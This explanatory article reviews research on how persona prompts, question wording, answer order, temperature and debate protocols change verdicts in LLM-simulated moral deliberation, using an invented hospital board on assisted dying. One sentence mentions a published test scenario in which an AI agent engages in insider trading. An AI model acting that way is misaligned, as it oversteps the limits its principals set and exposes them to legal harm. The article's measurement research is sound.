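# How prompt framing and persona descriptions change simulated moral deliberation

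## What is a simulated moral deliberation, and what must its designer choose?

In a simulated moral deliberation, a language model writes out how a person or group would reason about a moral question and what they would conclude. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question and a description of a person, it answers as that person, and the resulting character is called a simulated deliberator. The character may represent a real survey respondent, an invented citizen, or someone who holds a particular moral theory, and it may answer alone or sit on a panel that argues before voting.

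One use of simulated moral deliberation is to preview a public debate. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, describe the hope that policymakers could cheaply see which arguments will come up and where disagreement will persist. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) uses the term "proxy citizens" for models that stand in for the public. Another use is to explore the disagreements of an ethics committee. Zohny (2025) points out in *Simulating Ethics* that a hospital's committee typically meets with one set of members, so nobody learns what a different mix of viewpoints would have recommended. A simulation can take the same case to several panels. The most ambitious use is to substitute a simulation's conclusions for those people would reach after long reflection, an idea that goes back to proposals such as the AI researcher Paul Christiano's. Here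 the verdict that counts is that of an idealised deliberator, a hypothetical version of someone with more information, time or clarity of thought than anyone has.

### Six residents and a hospital

Take a town whose hospital board must decide whether to offer assisted dying. A doctor would supply a lethal drug to a terminally ill adult who is competent to decide and has asked for it, and the patient would take it. The law already allows this, so the only question is whether this hospital should do it. The board asks a designer to simulate six residents:

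- Margaret, 71, a retired ward nurse and practising Catholic, who cared for her husband until he died of motor neurone disease
- Tom, 34, a lorry driver with no religion
- Shirin, 45, a family doctor
- Alan, 58, a wheelchair user who campaigns for disability rights
- Joyce, 80, who lives in a care home
- Ben, 22, a student who volunteers at the hospital

The designer must choose where the simulated participants come from, and practice varies. In one part of their work, Jang and colleagues used ready-made profiles of Korean citizens, balanced by sex, age, education and region; in another, they used survey records of real respondents, which gave age, sex, province, occupation and party. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) drew 500 personas at random from all the combinations of six attributes. Zohny started from moral theories and professional roles, and gave each one a guiding principle, typical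 questions, decision criteria and a list of "forbidden moves".

### From the persona prompt to the verdict

The persona prompt is the text that tells the model whom to simulate. It usually sits in the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. Anthropic's *system prompts* page for Claude users recommends putting the role there and everything else in the user's message. Even a one-sentence role affects behaviour and tone, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*.

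Persona content (the facts a prompt includes about a person) can vary separately from persona format (how the prompt presents those facts). In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 studies and found five main types of persona. For Margaret, these would be a first-person statement ("I am a retired nurse"), a second-person statement ("You are a retired nurse"), a preference ("I never miss Sunday Mass"), a record of conversations she has had, or a table of survey answers ("Age: 71"). *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) compares survey answers with a story about the same person.

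The designer must also tell the model what to do with the description. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tries three instructions: immerse yourself in this persona, predict this individual's most likely response, and answer as a real person with these traits. In principle, these are different tasks. Someone forecasting Margaret's vote might go by what most Catholics her age think, while someone playing her might reason from her memories of her husband to a conclusion that few people who fit her description share.

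The description also doesn't determine who Margaret is. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares the model to an improvising performer rather than an actor who has studied a part in advance. At any point, many characters are consistent with the text so far, and the conversation gradually narrows them down. The line about Margaret leaves open whether she thinks her husband died badly, so the model has to fill that in, and it may do so differently the next time.

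The designer next writes the moral case, stating the facts (who qualifies, what the doctor does, whether staff may refuse to take part) and then wording the question. "Should our hospital offer assisted dying?" and "Should our hospital help terminally ill patients to end their lives?" can describe the same policy. If Margaret votes yes to the first and no to the second, that is a framing effect, meaning a change of verdict caused by a change of presentation that leaves the morally relevant facts the same. Deciding whether those facts are the same requires some judgement. A resident who regards assisted dying as killing may say that the first wording hides the fact that matters most, and on that view the two questions differ in substance.

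The answer format is the form in which the designer requests the verdict, which can be yes or no, labelled options, a rating scale, or free text. In their main survey, Jang and colleagues show two positions as plain, unlabelled sentences in random order, with no neutral option, and require the model to copy one word for word into JSON, a layout that software can read. They also try versions with a neutral option, with the labels A and B, and with a separate rating from 0 to 2 for each position. Zohny gives every panel the same four policies to choose from. With free text, Joyce could answer that the hospital should go ahead only if a second doctor from outside agrees, which a yes-or-no question rules out. *Too Open for Opinion?* similarly notes that open-ended prompting produces arguments nobody could have listed beforehand. But someone, or another model, then has to interpret the prose,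 and two readers may disagree about which verdict Joyce gave.

A designer can ask the model for its vote straight away or tell it to think step by step first, which researchers call a chain-of-thought instruction. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) lists this among its design choices, along with the model, the amount of persona detail and whether the output must be in JSON. Some recent models have a default for this choice. Anthropic's *migration guide* states that, by default, Claude Opus 5 reasons before answering and does not show the user the text of that reasoning. A designer who accepts these defaults gets Margaret's vote and any explanation that accompanies it, but not the earlier reasoning.

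For the residents to discuss the matter, the designer needs an interaction protocol, which sets who speaks when and what each speaker has seen. Jang and colleagues use six agents, who each speak once per round, in random order, for three rounds. Each agent reads the full transcript before adding two to four sentences. Zohny's panels give opening statements, then rebuttals, and then vote by secret ballot. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* pairs two personas that began on opposite sides and has them take turns for up to five rounds. Any of these protocols would suit the six residents.

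The last step is to record the verdict. The designer must choose between Tom's final speech and his private vote, which may differ. Jang and colleagues use the private vote, which they collect before the debate and after each round and never feed back into the discussion. The designer then combines the six votes into one verdict. A simple majority is the obvious rule, but six votes can split three to three, so the designer must decide beforehand whether a tie means that the hospital does nothing, the panel debates for another round, or the board is told that the residents disagree.

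### Where chance comes in

Running exactly the same prompts twice can produce different verdicts, because of the way a language model generates text. At each step the model assigns a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the high scorers. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

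$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the next word is Tom's vote, which can only be "yes" or "no", and "yes" scores one point higher. Tom votes yes 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of yes votes approaches 100%.

If all six residents on a panel leaned towards yes by that same one point and voted independently at temperature 1, the panel would produce a majority for assisted dying in about 80% of runs, a tie in about 15% and a majority against in about 5%. A board that ran the simulation once and got a majority against could not tell that this result was rare.

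Setting the temperature to zero is only a partial remedy, because identical inputs may still produce different outputs, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Some models don't allow it. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 reject any temperature other than the default, and a contributor to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept such settings either. The designer of the town's panel should therefore expect to run it many times and report how often each verdict came up.

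### Which choices concern the people

The designer chooses facts about the simulated people, facts about the moral case, and the setup, which is everything else. The table sorts these choices for the hospital panel.

| Choice | Two ways to make it in the example | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the panel | Alan, or a neighbour of his | People |
| Persona content | Mention Margaret's husband, or leave him out | People |
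| Facts of the policy | Staff may refuse to take part, or may not | Moral case |
| Model | One company's model, or another's | Setup |
| Persona format | "You are Margaret", or a table of her details | Setup |
| Instruction | Play Margaret, or predict her vote | Setup |
| Wording of the question | "Offer assisted dying", or "help patients to end their lives" | Setup |
| Order of the options | "Yes" first, or "no" first | Setup |
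| Answer format | Yes or no, or a rating from 1 to 7 | Setup |
| Reasoning | Vote at once, or think first | Setup |
| Interaction protocol | Shirin speaks first, or last | Setup |
| Recording and counting | Private vote, or final speech | Setup |
| Temperature and number of runs | One run at 1, or fifty | Setup |

Setup choices multiply quickly. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026), a study of personas in multiple-choice tests, crosses four ways of presenting the persona with four ways of presenting the question and three temperatures, which makes 48 settings for each combination of persona and model.

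Some choices are harder to classify than the table suggests. The designer chooses to replace Alan, but doing so changes the people, so a different verdict afterwards is not a framing effect. Zohny made this kind of substitution between two panels on ventilator rationing. Changing the persona format is supposed to leave the facts the same, but a story about Margaret will nearly always contain details that a table of her answers does not, so switching between the two also changes some of the content.

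The "forbidden moves" are a more serious case. Zohny's Catholic Bioethicist is not allowed to justify euthanasia or physician-assisted suicide. That rule may have little effect on a panel about ventilators, but if the designer gave it to Margaret, her vote would be nearly settled before anyone spoke. If Margaret has told someone that she accepts her Church's teaching on this point, the rule is a fact about her and belongs to the persona content. If the designer inferred it from the word "Catholic", it seems more accurate to call it part of the setup, since many practising Catholics disagree with their Church on something and Margaret might be one of them.

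### Whose verdict is it?

Suppose the designer keeps the same six residents and policy and changes only the order of the answers, listing "no" before "yes", and over many runs the typical result changes from 4–2 in favour to 4–2 against. The board would still receive a verdict with reasons from each resident, and those reasons may all sound in character. But it would be unclear whether the verdict reflected the residents' views or the designer's setup.

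The effect could still be the residents' own, since real people also respond to the order and wording of questions, and a faithful simulation of them should too. It could instead come from the model. Zohny raises the possibility that a panel's majority reflects inclinations of the underlying model that no persona prompt asked for. Or the residents, as described, may have no settled view, in which case the designer decided the outcome by putting one word before another. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how large the effect is, which parts of the setup produce it, and how it compares with the same effect in people.

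This question differs from the more familiar one of whether simulated people give the same answers as real survey respondents. Jang and colleagues treat that as a separate condition, "opinion representation", which requires simulated opinions to be distributed across demographic groups as they are in the population. A simulation can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. If a model voted yes for all six residents under every wording and every order, its results would be perfectly stable, but they would be wrong if the town is divided. A designer could also adjust the wording until the simulated votes matched a poll of the town, but the match might disappear with the next rewording.

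When a simulation is meant to preview public debate, researchers can in principle check it against a poll or a real citizens' panel. But when it is meant to stand in for an idealised deliberator, such as a version of Margaret who has thought about assisted dying for a hundred years, there are no respondents to compare it with. One of the few things anyone can still test is whether the verdict stays the same when the setup changes.

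## How can one measure how much of a verdict comes from the setup?

The simplest test is to change one feature of the setup and count how many verdicts change. The share that changes is the flip rate. The hospital's designer could ask each simulated resident a few dozen moral questions, each in two different wordings. If 30 out of 100 verdicts change after a rewording, the flip rate for that rewording is 30%.

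### The noise floor

Whether 30% is a lot depends on the noise floor, which is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when the designer reruns the same prompt. At temperature 1, Tom votes yes 73% of the time, so two runs of his unchanged prompt give different verdicts in 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 39%, of pairs. A rewording that had no influence on Tom would therefore still have a flip rate of about 39%.

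More generally, suppose a resident approves with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under the other, and the designer compares one run of each. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

$$\text{average noise floor of the two wordings} = p(1-p) + q(1-q)$$

and subtracting the second from the first leaves $(p-q)^2$. Because of the square, flip rates are a poor way to detect small effects. If a rewording lowers a resident's approval from 0.9 to 0.8, the flip rate is 26% and the noise floor 25%. The effect is real, but the designer would do better to run each wording many times and compare the two approval rates directly.

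In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models say who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, against an average noise floor of 8.3%. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%. The floor differs a good deal between models. Trivial edits flipped 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, above its floor of 3.9%, and 8.2% of DeepSeek V3's, below its floor of 13.4%.

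A flip rate can be lower than its noise floor because van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the two differently. Their floor is the share of dilemmas on which three identical runs were not unanimous, whereas they counted a flip when a single run of the edited text differed from the majority of those three runs. Three runs have more chances to disagree among themselves than one further run has to differ from their majority. If only two verdicts were possible, chance alone would produce flips at between one third and two thirds of the rate of three-run disagreement, so a comparable floor would be roughly 3% to 6%. The forum's dilemmas allow five verdicts, so this correction is only rough, but it suggests that trivial edits do change a few verdicts. It does not undermine the much larger effect of point of view.

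Setting the temperature to zero lowers the noise floor but doesn't make the comparison more informative. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that a model that always picks the most probable next word gives the same answer every time, even when its probabilities are almost evenly split. Suppose a rewording moves Tom's probability of voting yes from 0.51 to 0.49. At temperature zero, he would vote yes every time under the old wording and no every time under the new one. The flip rate would be 100% and the noise floor 0%, even though the probability changed by only two percentage points.

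Refusals can also distort the noise floor. If a model refused on every run to discuss assisted dying, counting the refusals as identical answers would show perfect agreement. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which runs the same survey question with ten random seeds, treats the noise as undefined when fewer than two runs give a valid answer.

### Splitting the variation

Even a flip rate far above its noise floor doesn't show the hospital board whether the influence of the wording is large or small compared with the differences between the residents. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier research on prompts because an experiment that varies one feature of the prompt while keeping the persona fixed has nothing to compare the effect with. To make the comparison, the designer has to run every resident under every wording, then work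 out how much of the variation in verdicts is associated with the residents and how much with the wording.

Psychologists developed a method for this long before language models. Classical test theory treated a person's test score as a true score plus a single random error. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963), in *Theory of generalizability*, instead asked how well one can generalise from a single observation to a universe of observations. A pupil's essay mark, for example, depends on the topic and the marker as well as on the pupil, and the school would have accepted other topics and markers. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, works through such a case, in which the investigator decides which topics and markers would be acceptable, has every marker grade every pupil on every topic, and estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from each source. The approach became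 known as generalizability theory. Most researchers date it from a 1972 book by Cronbach and others, according to Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, though the research behind the book was done mainly in the 1960s.

In a simulated deliberation, the simulated people take the place of the pupils, and wordings, option orders and models take the place of topics and markers. Count approval as 1 and rejection as 0. The verdict $V$ of person $i$ under setup $j$ on a particular run $r$ is then

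$$V_{ijr} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

The first term, $\mu$, is the average approval over all people and setups. The person effect $a_i$ is how far person $i$'s average lies above or below $\mu$, and the setup effect $b_j$ is how far setup $j$'s average does. The interaction $c_{ij}$ is the difference between person $i$'s approval under setup $j$ and the sum $\mu + a_i + b_j$. The last term, $e_{ijr}$, is chance, the difference between the verdict on run $r$ and person $i$'s probability of approving under setup $j$.

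Each of these terms except $\mu$ varies, and if every person meets every setup equally often, the variances add up to the total variance of the verdicts. (A variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The setup share is

$$S = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{setup}} + \sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{person}} + \sigma^2_{\text{setup}} + \sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}$$

The ratio excludes chance variation because more runs can average it out without showing whether the people or the designer made the difference. The numerator includes the interaction, and that choice needs justifying.

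### Two residents and two wordings

This example has two residents, A and B, and two wordings of the hospital's question. In wording 1, the question is whether the hospital should "offer assisted dying", and in wording 2, it is whether the hospital should "help terminally ill patients to end their lives". The table gives four sets of made-up approval probabilities and what each set implies.

| Case | A under 1, 2 | B under 1, 2 | Person variance | Setup variance | Interaction variance | Chance variance | Setup share |
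|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Mostly wording | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Pure interaction | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Constant | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | undefined |

In the case of equal influence, A approves with an average probability of 0.7 and B with 0.3. The overall average is 0.5, so each resident's average differs from it by 0.2, and the person variance is 0.2², or 0.04. The two wordings also average 0.7 and 0.3, so the setup variance is also 0.04. Adding the person and wording effects to the overall average gives all four probabilities exactly (for example, 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9 for A under wording 1), so there is no interaction. The setup share is therefore 0.04 / 0.08, or one half.

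When the wording matters more, the residents' averages are 0.6 and 0.4, and the wordings' averages are 0.8 and 0.2. The variances are 0.01 and 0.09, so the setup share is nine tenths. Switching the wording changes a resident's approval by 0.6, while switching the resident changes approval by 0.2, so the wording has three times the person's influence on approval. The ratio of the variances is nine to one because variance squares these differences, so a share of variance exaggerates whichever influence is larger.

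In the pure interaction, the wording decides who approves. Under wording 1 it's almost always A, and under wording 2 it's almost always B. But A and B each average 0.5, and so do the two wordings, so anyone who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that neither the person nor the wording made any difference.

A pair of flip-rate experiments can supply the numerator of the setup share. With two wordings, the setup and interaction variances add up to a quarter of the average amount by which the flip rate exceeds the noise floor. For equal influence, the flip rate is 50% and the noise floor is 34%, so the two variances total 0.04. The denominator requires knowing how much the people differ.

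In practice the designer has to estimate the probabilities from runs. These estimates can be noisy, because chance variance in the first two cases in the table is larger than all the other variance combined. With ten runs, the estimate for a resident whose true probability is 0.5 will fall between 0.3 and 0.7 about nine times in ten, so a gap of 0.2 between two wordings can easily arise by chance. A single run for each combination of resident and wording is worse. Shavelson and Webb (1981) note in *Generalizability Theory* that it leaves the interaction and chance mixed together in one residual, and no later calculation can separate them.

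### Where the interaction belongs

Researchers disagree about which factor to credit with the interaction. *EigenBench* (2025), which scores combinations of model and persona on how well they live up to a set of values, credits the model with the variance between the models' averages and the persona with all the variation that remains within each model, including the interaction. That rule would give the setup a share of zero if it were applied to the pure interaction between A and B, with the wording in the model's place. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) counts the interaction of prompt and model as part of the prompt's variance, which is closer to the definition used above.

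Brennan's *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000) gives a principle for deciding whether the interaction counts as error or as part of the person's score. It is error if the conditions of measurement are a sample from many that would have done equally well, and part of the score if they are fixed, so that nobody wants to generalise beyond them. If the law prescribed the exact text of the hospital's question, Margaret's response to that text would be a fact about her vote, even though another text would have drawn a different response. But the designer of the town's panel could have written the question in dozens of ways and has no special reason for the one they picked. If Margaret's verdict depends on that pick, it seems right to attribute the dependence to the setup, even when other residents shift in the opposite direction and the average stays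 the same.

How much the wording matters also depends on what the board wants to know. In the case where the wording has most of the influence, A is more favourable than B by the same 0.2 under both wordings, so a board asking who is keener would get the same answer either way, but a board asking whether the residents approve would not. In the pure interaction, the expected number of approvals is one out of two under each wording, but which resident is in favour depends on the wording. Brennan's two articles draw this distinction with separate error terms for relative and absolute decisions. The setup share as defined here counts both changes in the level of approval and changes in who is keener, so it may be stricter than either kind of board needs.

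Large interactions are common in measurements of real people. Shavelson and Webb describe a study in which two interviewers each spoke to the same 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the survivors' anxiety. The differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84. The interaction between survivor and interviewer, which is the effect of their particular pairing, had almost the same variance, 1.82. One interviewer being harsher on average contributed only 0.49. In a California science test that Brennan analyses, the interaction between student and task had a larger variance than the differences between students (0.493 against 0.298).

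When the effect of format differs between personas, a variance decomposition without an interaction term can make this hard to see. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms and fill in a questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. They presented the same persona as ordinary sentences, as a set of seven-point ratings, or in a reworded version. Persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in scores and format for 0.5%, so they concluded that the results are robust to differences in the prompt. However, switching from sentences to ratings lowered the moderate persona's average score from 21.1 to 15.1, a large change on that scale, and raised the high persona's from 28.2 to 30.1. Because these changes are in opposite directions, much of the effect cancels out when averaged across personas. In those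 four averages alone, the format's average effect accounts for about 3% of the variation and the interaction for about 11%. The statistical model that produced the 0.5% had no interaction term, so any interaction was included in the residual along with chance variation.

### The share depends on the people and setups in the sample

Resident A approves at 0.9 under wording 1 and 0.5 under wording 2. When A is paired with B, the setup share is one half. If resident C, who approves at 0.8 and 0.4, replaces B, the share rises to 94%, even though the wording shifts each resident's approval by the same amount as before. The share rises because A and C differ less than A and B do, so the wording accounts for a larger fraction of the total variation. If the designer instead keeps A and B but compares two nearly identical wordings, which move each resident from 0.02 above their own average to 0.02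 below it, the setup share is about 1%.

This makes it risky to compare shares between studies. The 92.3% that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues attribute to the persona comes from personas designed to differ widely, with average scores of 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0 out of 36. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), where models with various personas responded to written situations calling for judgement, the persona accounted for 3.75% of the variance and the situation for 38.9%. The remaining 57.3% includes any interaction between persona and situation, so the persona may have mattered more than its own share implies. But the gap probably exists mainly because the two experiments varied different things over different ranges. Neither percentage measures how strongly language models respond to personas in general.

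The choice of setups matters as much. Messing analysed a benchmark in which three language models judge whether a chatbot's replies are safe. Rewording the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the estimated average rating, while the choice of judge contributed 43.8% and the interaction between wording and judge another 12.4%. A researcher who tested different wordings on only one judge would have missed the largest source of variation, and could not have told whether any effect of the wording was specific to that judge. The hospital faces a similar risk if a designer tests ten wordings on one company's model and reports that the panel's verdict is robust.

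The closest published measure to a setup share is the "artifact share" of Schwager and colleagues, which comes with the same qualification. They crossed five personas with five versions each of the persona's wording, the instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols that label the answers, and gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open-weight models. For each prompt, they recorded the model's probabilities for the five possible answers. They measured the difference between two prompts by how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to turn one set of probabilities into the other. The artifact share is the variation associated with the four features of presentation, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation associated with the persona. The calculation leaves out interactions between these factors.

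For many items the artifact share was above 50%, meaning that harmless-looking changes in presentation moved the answers more than changing the persona did. Larger models had lower shares, but some items stayed above 50% even at 14 billion parameters, the largest size tested. The researchers acknowledge that the personas may have included too little about personality to differ clearly, which would inflate the share, and that reversing the order of the answers, which they didn't try, might have raised it further. The experiment also doesn't show how presentation would affect larger models, or how the same models would answer moral questions.

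None of this makes the setup share arbitrary. Brennan accepts that another investigator might admit different topics and markers, and asks only that each say which ones they admit, so that others can judge whether the result bears on their own concerns. For the hospital, the relevant people are the six residents, or people who differ from one another as much as the town's population does, and the relevant setups are those a competent designer might have chosen. A share measured over these people and setups would answer the board's question. It should be reported along with the differences in approval. If A were at 0.52 and 0.50 and B at 0.51 and 0.49, the setup share would be 80%, but the differences would be too small to matter.

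### Cases that are already decided

If the residents were asked whether the hospital may kill patients to free up beds, all of them would presumably say no, however the question was worded. A test made up of such questions would find almost no influence from the setup, even if the setup strongly affected the model's answers to harder questions.

The way a model turns scores into probabilities explains this. Suppose a rewording adds one point to the score of "yes" relative to "no". For a resident who was evenly split, the probability of yes rises from 50% to 73%. For one who already favoured yes by four points, it rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%, because it was already close to 100%. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, too, verdicts were most likely to flip after an edit on dilemmas where the model disagreed with itself between identical runs. Their fitted curves put the chance of a flip at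 15% to 25% for dilemmas with little such disagreement and 35% to 55% for those with a lot.

Small effects can have different causes. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten recent models on a set of moral dilemmas, using paired questions that separate a model's position from its response to the form of the question. Huang then estimated each model's susceptibility to the question's form separately from how decided the model was. Among the configurations with small average effects, GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to evenly split on 17 of 18 dilemmas and its answers still barely moved, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash was close to evenly split on only three, and Huang's estimates suggest two strong pulls in opposite directions that had little effect on the other dilemmas because the model was already decided. Claude Opus 5 at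 maximum reasoning was so decided that the data couldn't show whether it was susceptible.

A model's verdict may also stay the same across setups because the test appeared in its training. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) rewrote a published scenario about insider trading by an AI agent, changing names, tools, formatting and sentences but not the decision, and ran each version 300 times. For DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2, the rate of a given decision varied by about 70 percentage points between versions, far more than chance could produce with that many runs. The paper allows two explanations for the models whose verdict didn't change. Either their position on insider trading is firm, or training taught them to recognise this scenario and refuse. Only new cases could distinguish these explanations. A designer testing the hospital panel would do well to include unpublished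 questions that divide the residents.

### The simulator that always gives the same answer

Suppose the simulator approves with probability 0.8 for every resident under every wording, as in the last row of the table. Rewording the question gives a flip rate of 32%, which equals the noise floor, so the simulator is perfectly robust by any measure that considers only the setup. It is robust because its verdicts don't depend on which resident it simulates, so Alan and Margaret are as likely to approve as Ben. The setup share is zero divided by zero, which at least signals a problem, whereas a designer who reported only the setup variance would see zero and get no warning.

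*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) had 42 models answer reading questions as students of low, middle and high ability. On average, the high-ability students scored only 0.56 percentage points better than the low-ability ones, and the three groups came out in the right order in only 8 of the 42 models. The personas changed the answers to 23% of questions in the typical model, but these changes had almost nothing to do with ability. Schwager and colleagues found a related failure in their smallest models. Llama-3.2-1B barely reacted to some parts of the prompt, which the researchers attribute to the model's failure to process them.

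It therefore helps to report the variation between people separately from the stability of each person's answers, as Costa and Vicente (2026) do for moral questionnaires in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. But even a simulator with large differences between people and none between setups may misrepresent the people. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the variance left unexplained by 31 recorded attributes of real survey respondents was 0.81 for the people's own answers, but only 0.26 for Gemini and 0.15 for GPT-5-mini when the models answered as those people. The description determined more of the models' answers than of the real people's. If a simulated Margaret opposed assisted dying in every wording because the prompt says "Catholic", her answers would add to the person variance and lower the setup share, even though her husband's death might have persuaded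 the real Margaret otherwise.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* measures what such simulations miss, using people who answered the same survey questions more than once. About 61% of the variance in how individuals departed from the average answer to a question was stable over time, and the rest was noise. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of the stable part that was specific to a person and a question, while language models given detailed personas recovered about 10%. Finding this shortfall required the people's own answers, because rerunning the models or rewording the prompt would not reveal it.

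## Does rewriting a moral question change the verdict?

Trivial edits to a moral question change few verdicts, at least in large models. Retelling the story from another point of view or changing the task in the prompt changes many more. The most detailed evidence comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who varied both forum posts and the instructions for judging them.

### Editing the story

The study used posts from January to March 2025 to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 edited versions of each post, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged every version. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was to blame, or that the post gave too little information.

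Three of the edits were trivial: removing a background sentence, changing a detail such as the time of day, or adding an irrelevant remark. Two changed the narration. One kept the first person but removed the forum's slang and ended with "Am I at fault?", and the other retold the events in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person". The last six each added a sentence meant to persuade, three against the narrator (for example, "Most people I talked to say I overreacted") and three in the narrator's favour.

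The persuasive sentences flipped 10.8% of verdicts, compared with 7.5% for the trivial edits and 24.3% for the changes of viewpoint. The third-person version flipped more verdicts (27.3%) than the other viewpoint version (21.3%). When the viewpoint changed, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict least often (17.2%) and Qwen most often (30.2%).

Across the 11 edits, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was blamed. The rest were changes such as "the other person is at fault" becoming "no one is at fault". The models differed widely, with 28% of GPT-4.1's flips changing whether the narrator was blamed, compared with 78% of Qwen's.

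Two reviewers read 100 edited posts to check whether the rewriting had preserved the core conflict, and both judged that it had in every post. However, one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8, and they agreed on which posts had changed no more often than chance would predict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also acknowledge that changing the viewpoint can subtly alter how deliberate an act seems, which may be morally relevant.

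The prompt changed along with the viewpoint, which is a larger complication. The models judged whether the writer of each original post was "the asshole", using the forum's own labels, but chose from labels such as "At_Fault" and "No_One_At_Fault" for the rewritten posts. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday may be at fault without being an asshole, so a model could reasonably answer these two questions differently. The 24.3% therefore combines the effects of a new narrator, plainer language and new labels, and the published results don't separate them.

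A more demanding test describes the same conflict once from each party's side. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tested a model with such a benchmark before and after training it to argue about moral questions. The training roughly halved how often the model's verdict changed when the answer options swapped places, from 14.3% to 6.6% of pairs. But it barely changed how often the model sided with whoever was telling the story, which went from 45.3% to 44.0% of cases.

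### Text that has nothing to do with the case

Adding irrelevant text is a cleaner test than changing the viewpoint, since the verdict clearly shouldn't depend on it. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) began moral questions with short passages describing, for example, a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work, or a foul smell. They left out events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their usual duties.

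Unpleasant passages generally made the models choose the rule-abiding action less often and judge other people more harshly. The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B. Even when one action was clearly better, its probability of choosing that action fell by more than 30 percentage points on average. Across the models, unpleasant passages lowered this probability by at most about 10 points more than neutral ones did, so most of Llama's drop must have come from the extra text itself rather than its mood. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, the other small models, also shifted, while most of the comparisons for GPT-4.1 showed no significant effect. The passages averaged 941 characters, and the questions in one of the tests averaged only 57, so this was a more severe test than adding a passing remark to a long post.

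Newer models seem to handle irrelevant remarks well. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asks Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 pro for advice on a dilemma. Small talk about the weather had no real influence. But putting the argument against an action before the argument for it, instead of after, changed 13% to 22% of judgments, depending on the model, and spreading the two arguments over separate messages changed 10% to 24%.

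Those percentages are hard to compare with flip rates at higher temperatures. The researchers ran each model at temperature zero with one random seed to rule out sampling noise. At that setting, a tiny change in leaning can reverse a verdict, as it did for Tom. The results show that argument order often decides close cases, but they don't measure how far it moves the model's leaning in a typical case.

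### Cues that may count as evidence

In one of the posts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva discuss, a man's girlfriend asks him to make her a cup of Earl Grey. Caffeine has often given her severe anxiety, so he asks if she is sure and tries to nudge her to reconsider. She is upset, and now feels she couldn't turn to him if she became anxious later. He ends the post by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision.

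Three of the four models blamed no one, and the fourth blamed the poster's girlfriend. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." They meant this edit to help him, but those three models switched to blaming him. Claude called him "paternalistic", and Qwen called him "judgmental and unsupportive". Of the 26 verdict changes recorded for this post, 24 went from clearing him to blaming him.

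This looks like a framing effect because what happened over the tea is the same in both versions, but the new sentence also changes what the reader knows about the man. He doubts himself in the original, while in the edited version he has heard that he hurt her and sees nothing to reconsider. A reader could reasonably think worse of him for that. In the models' explanations, though, the blame was for the conversation itself, which is harder to defend.

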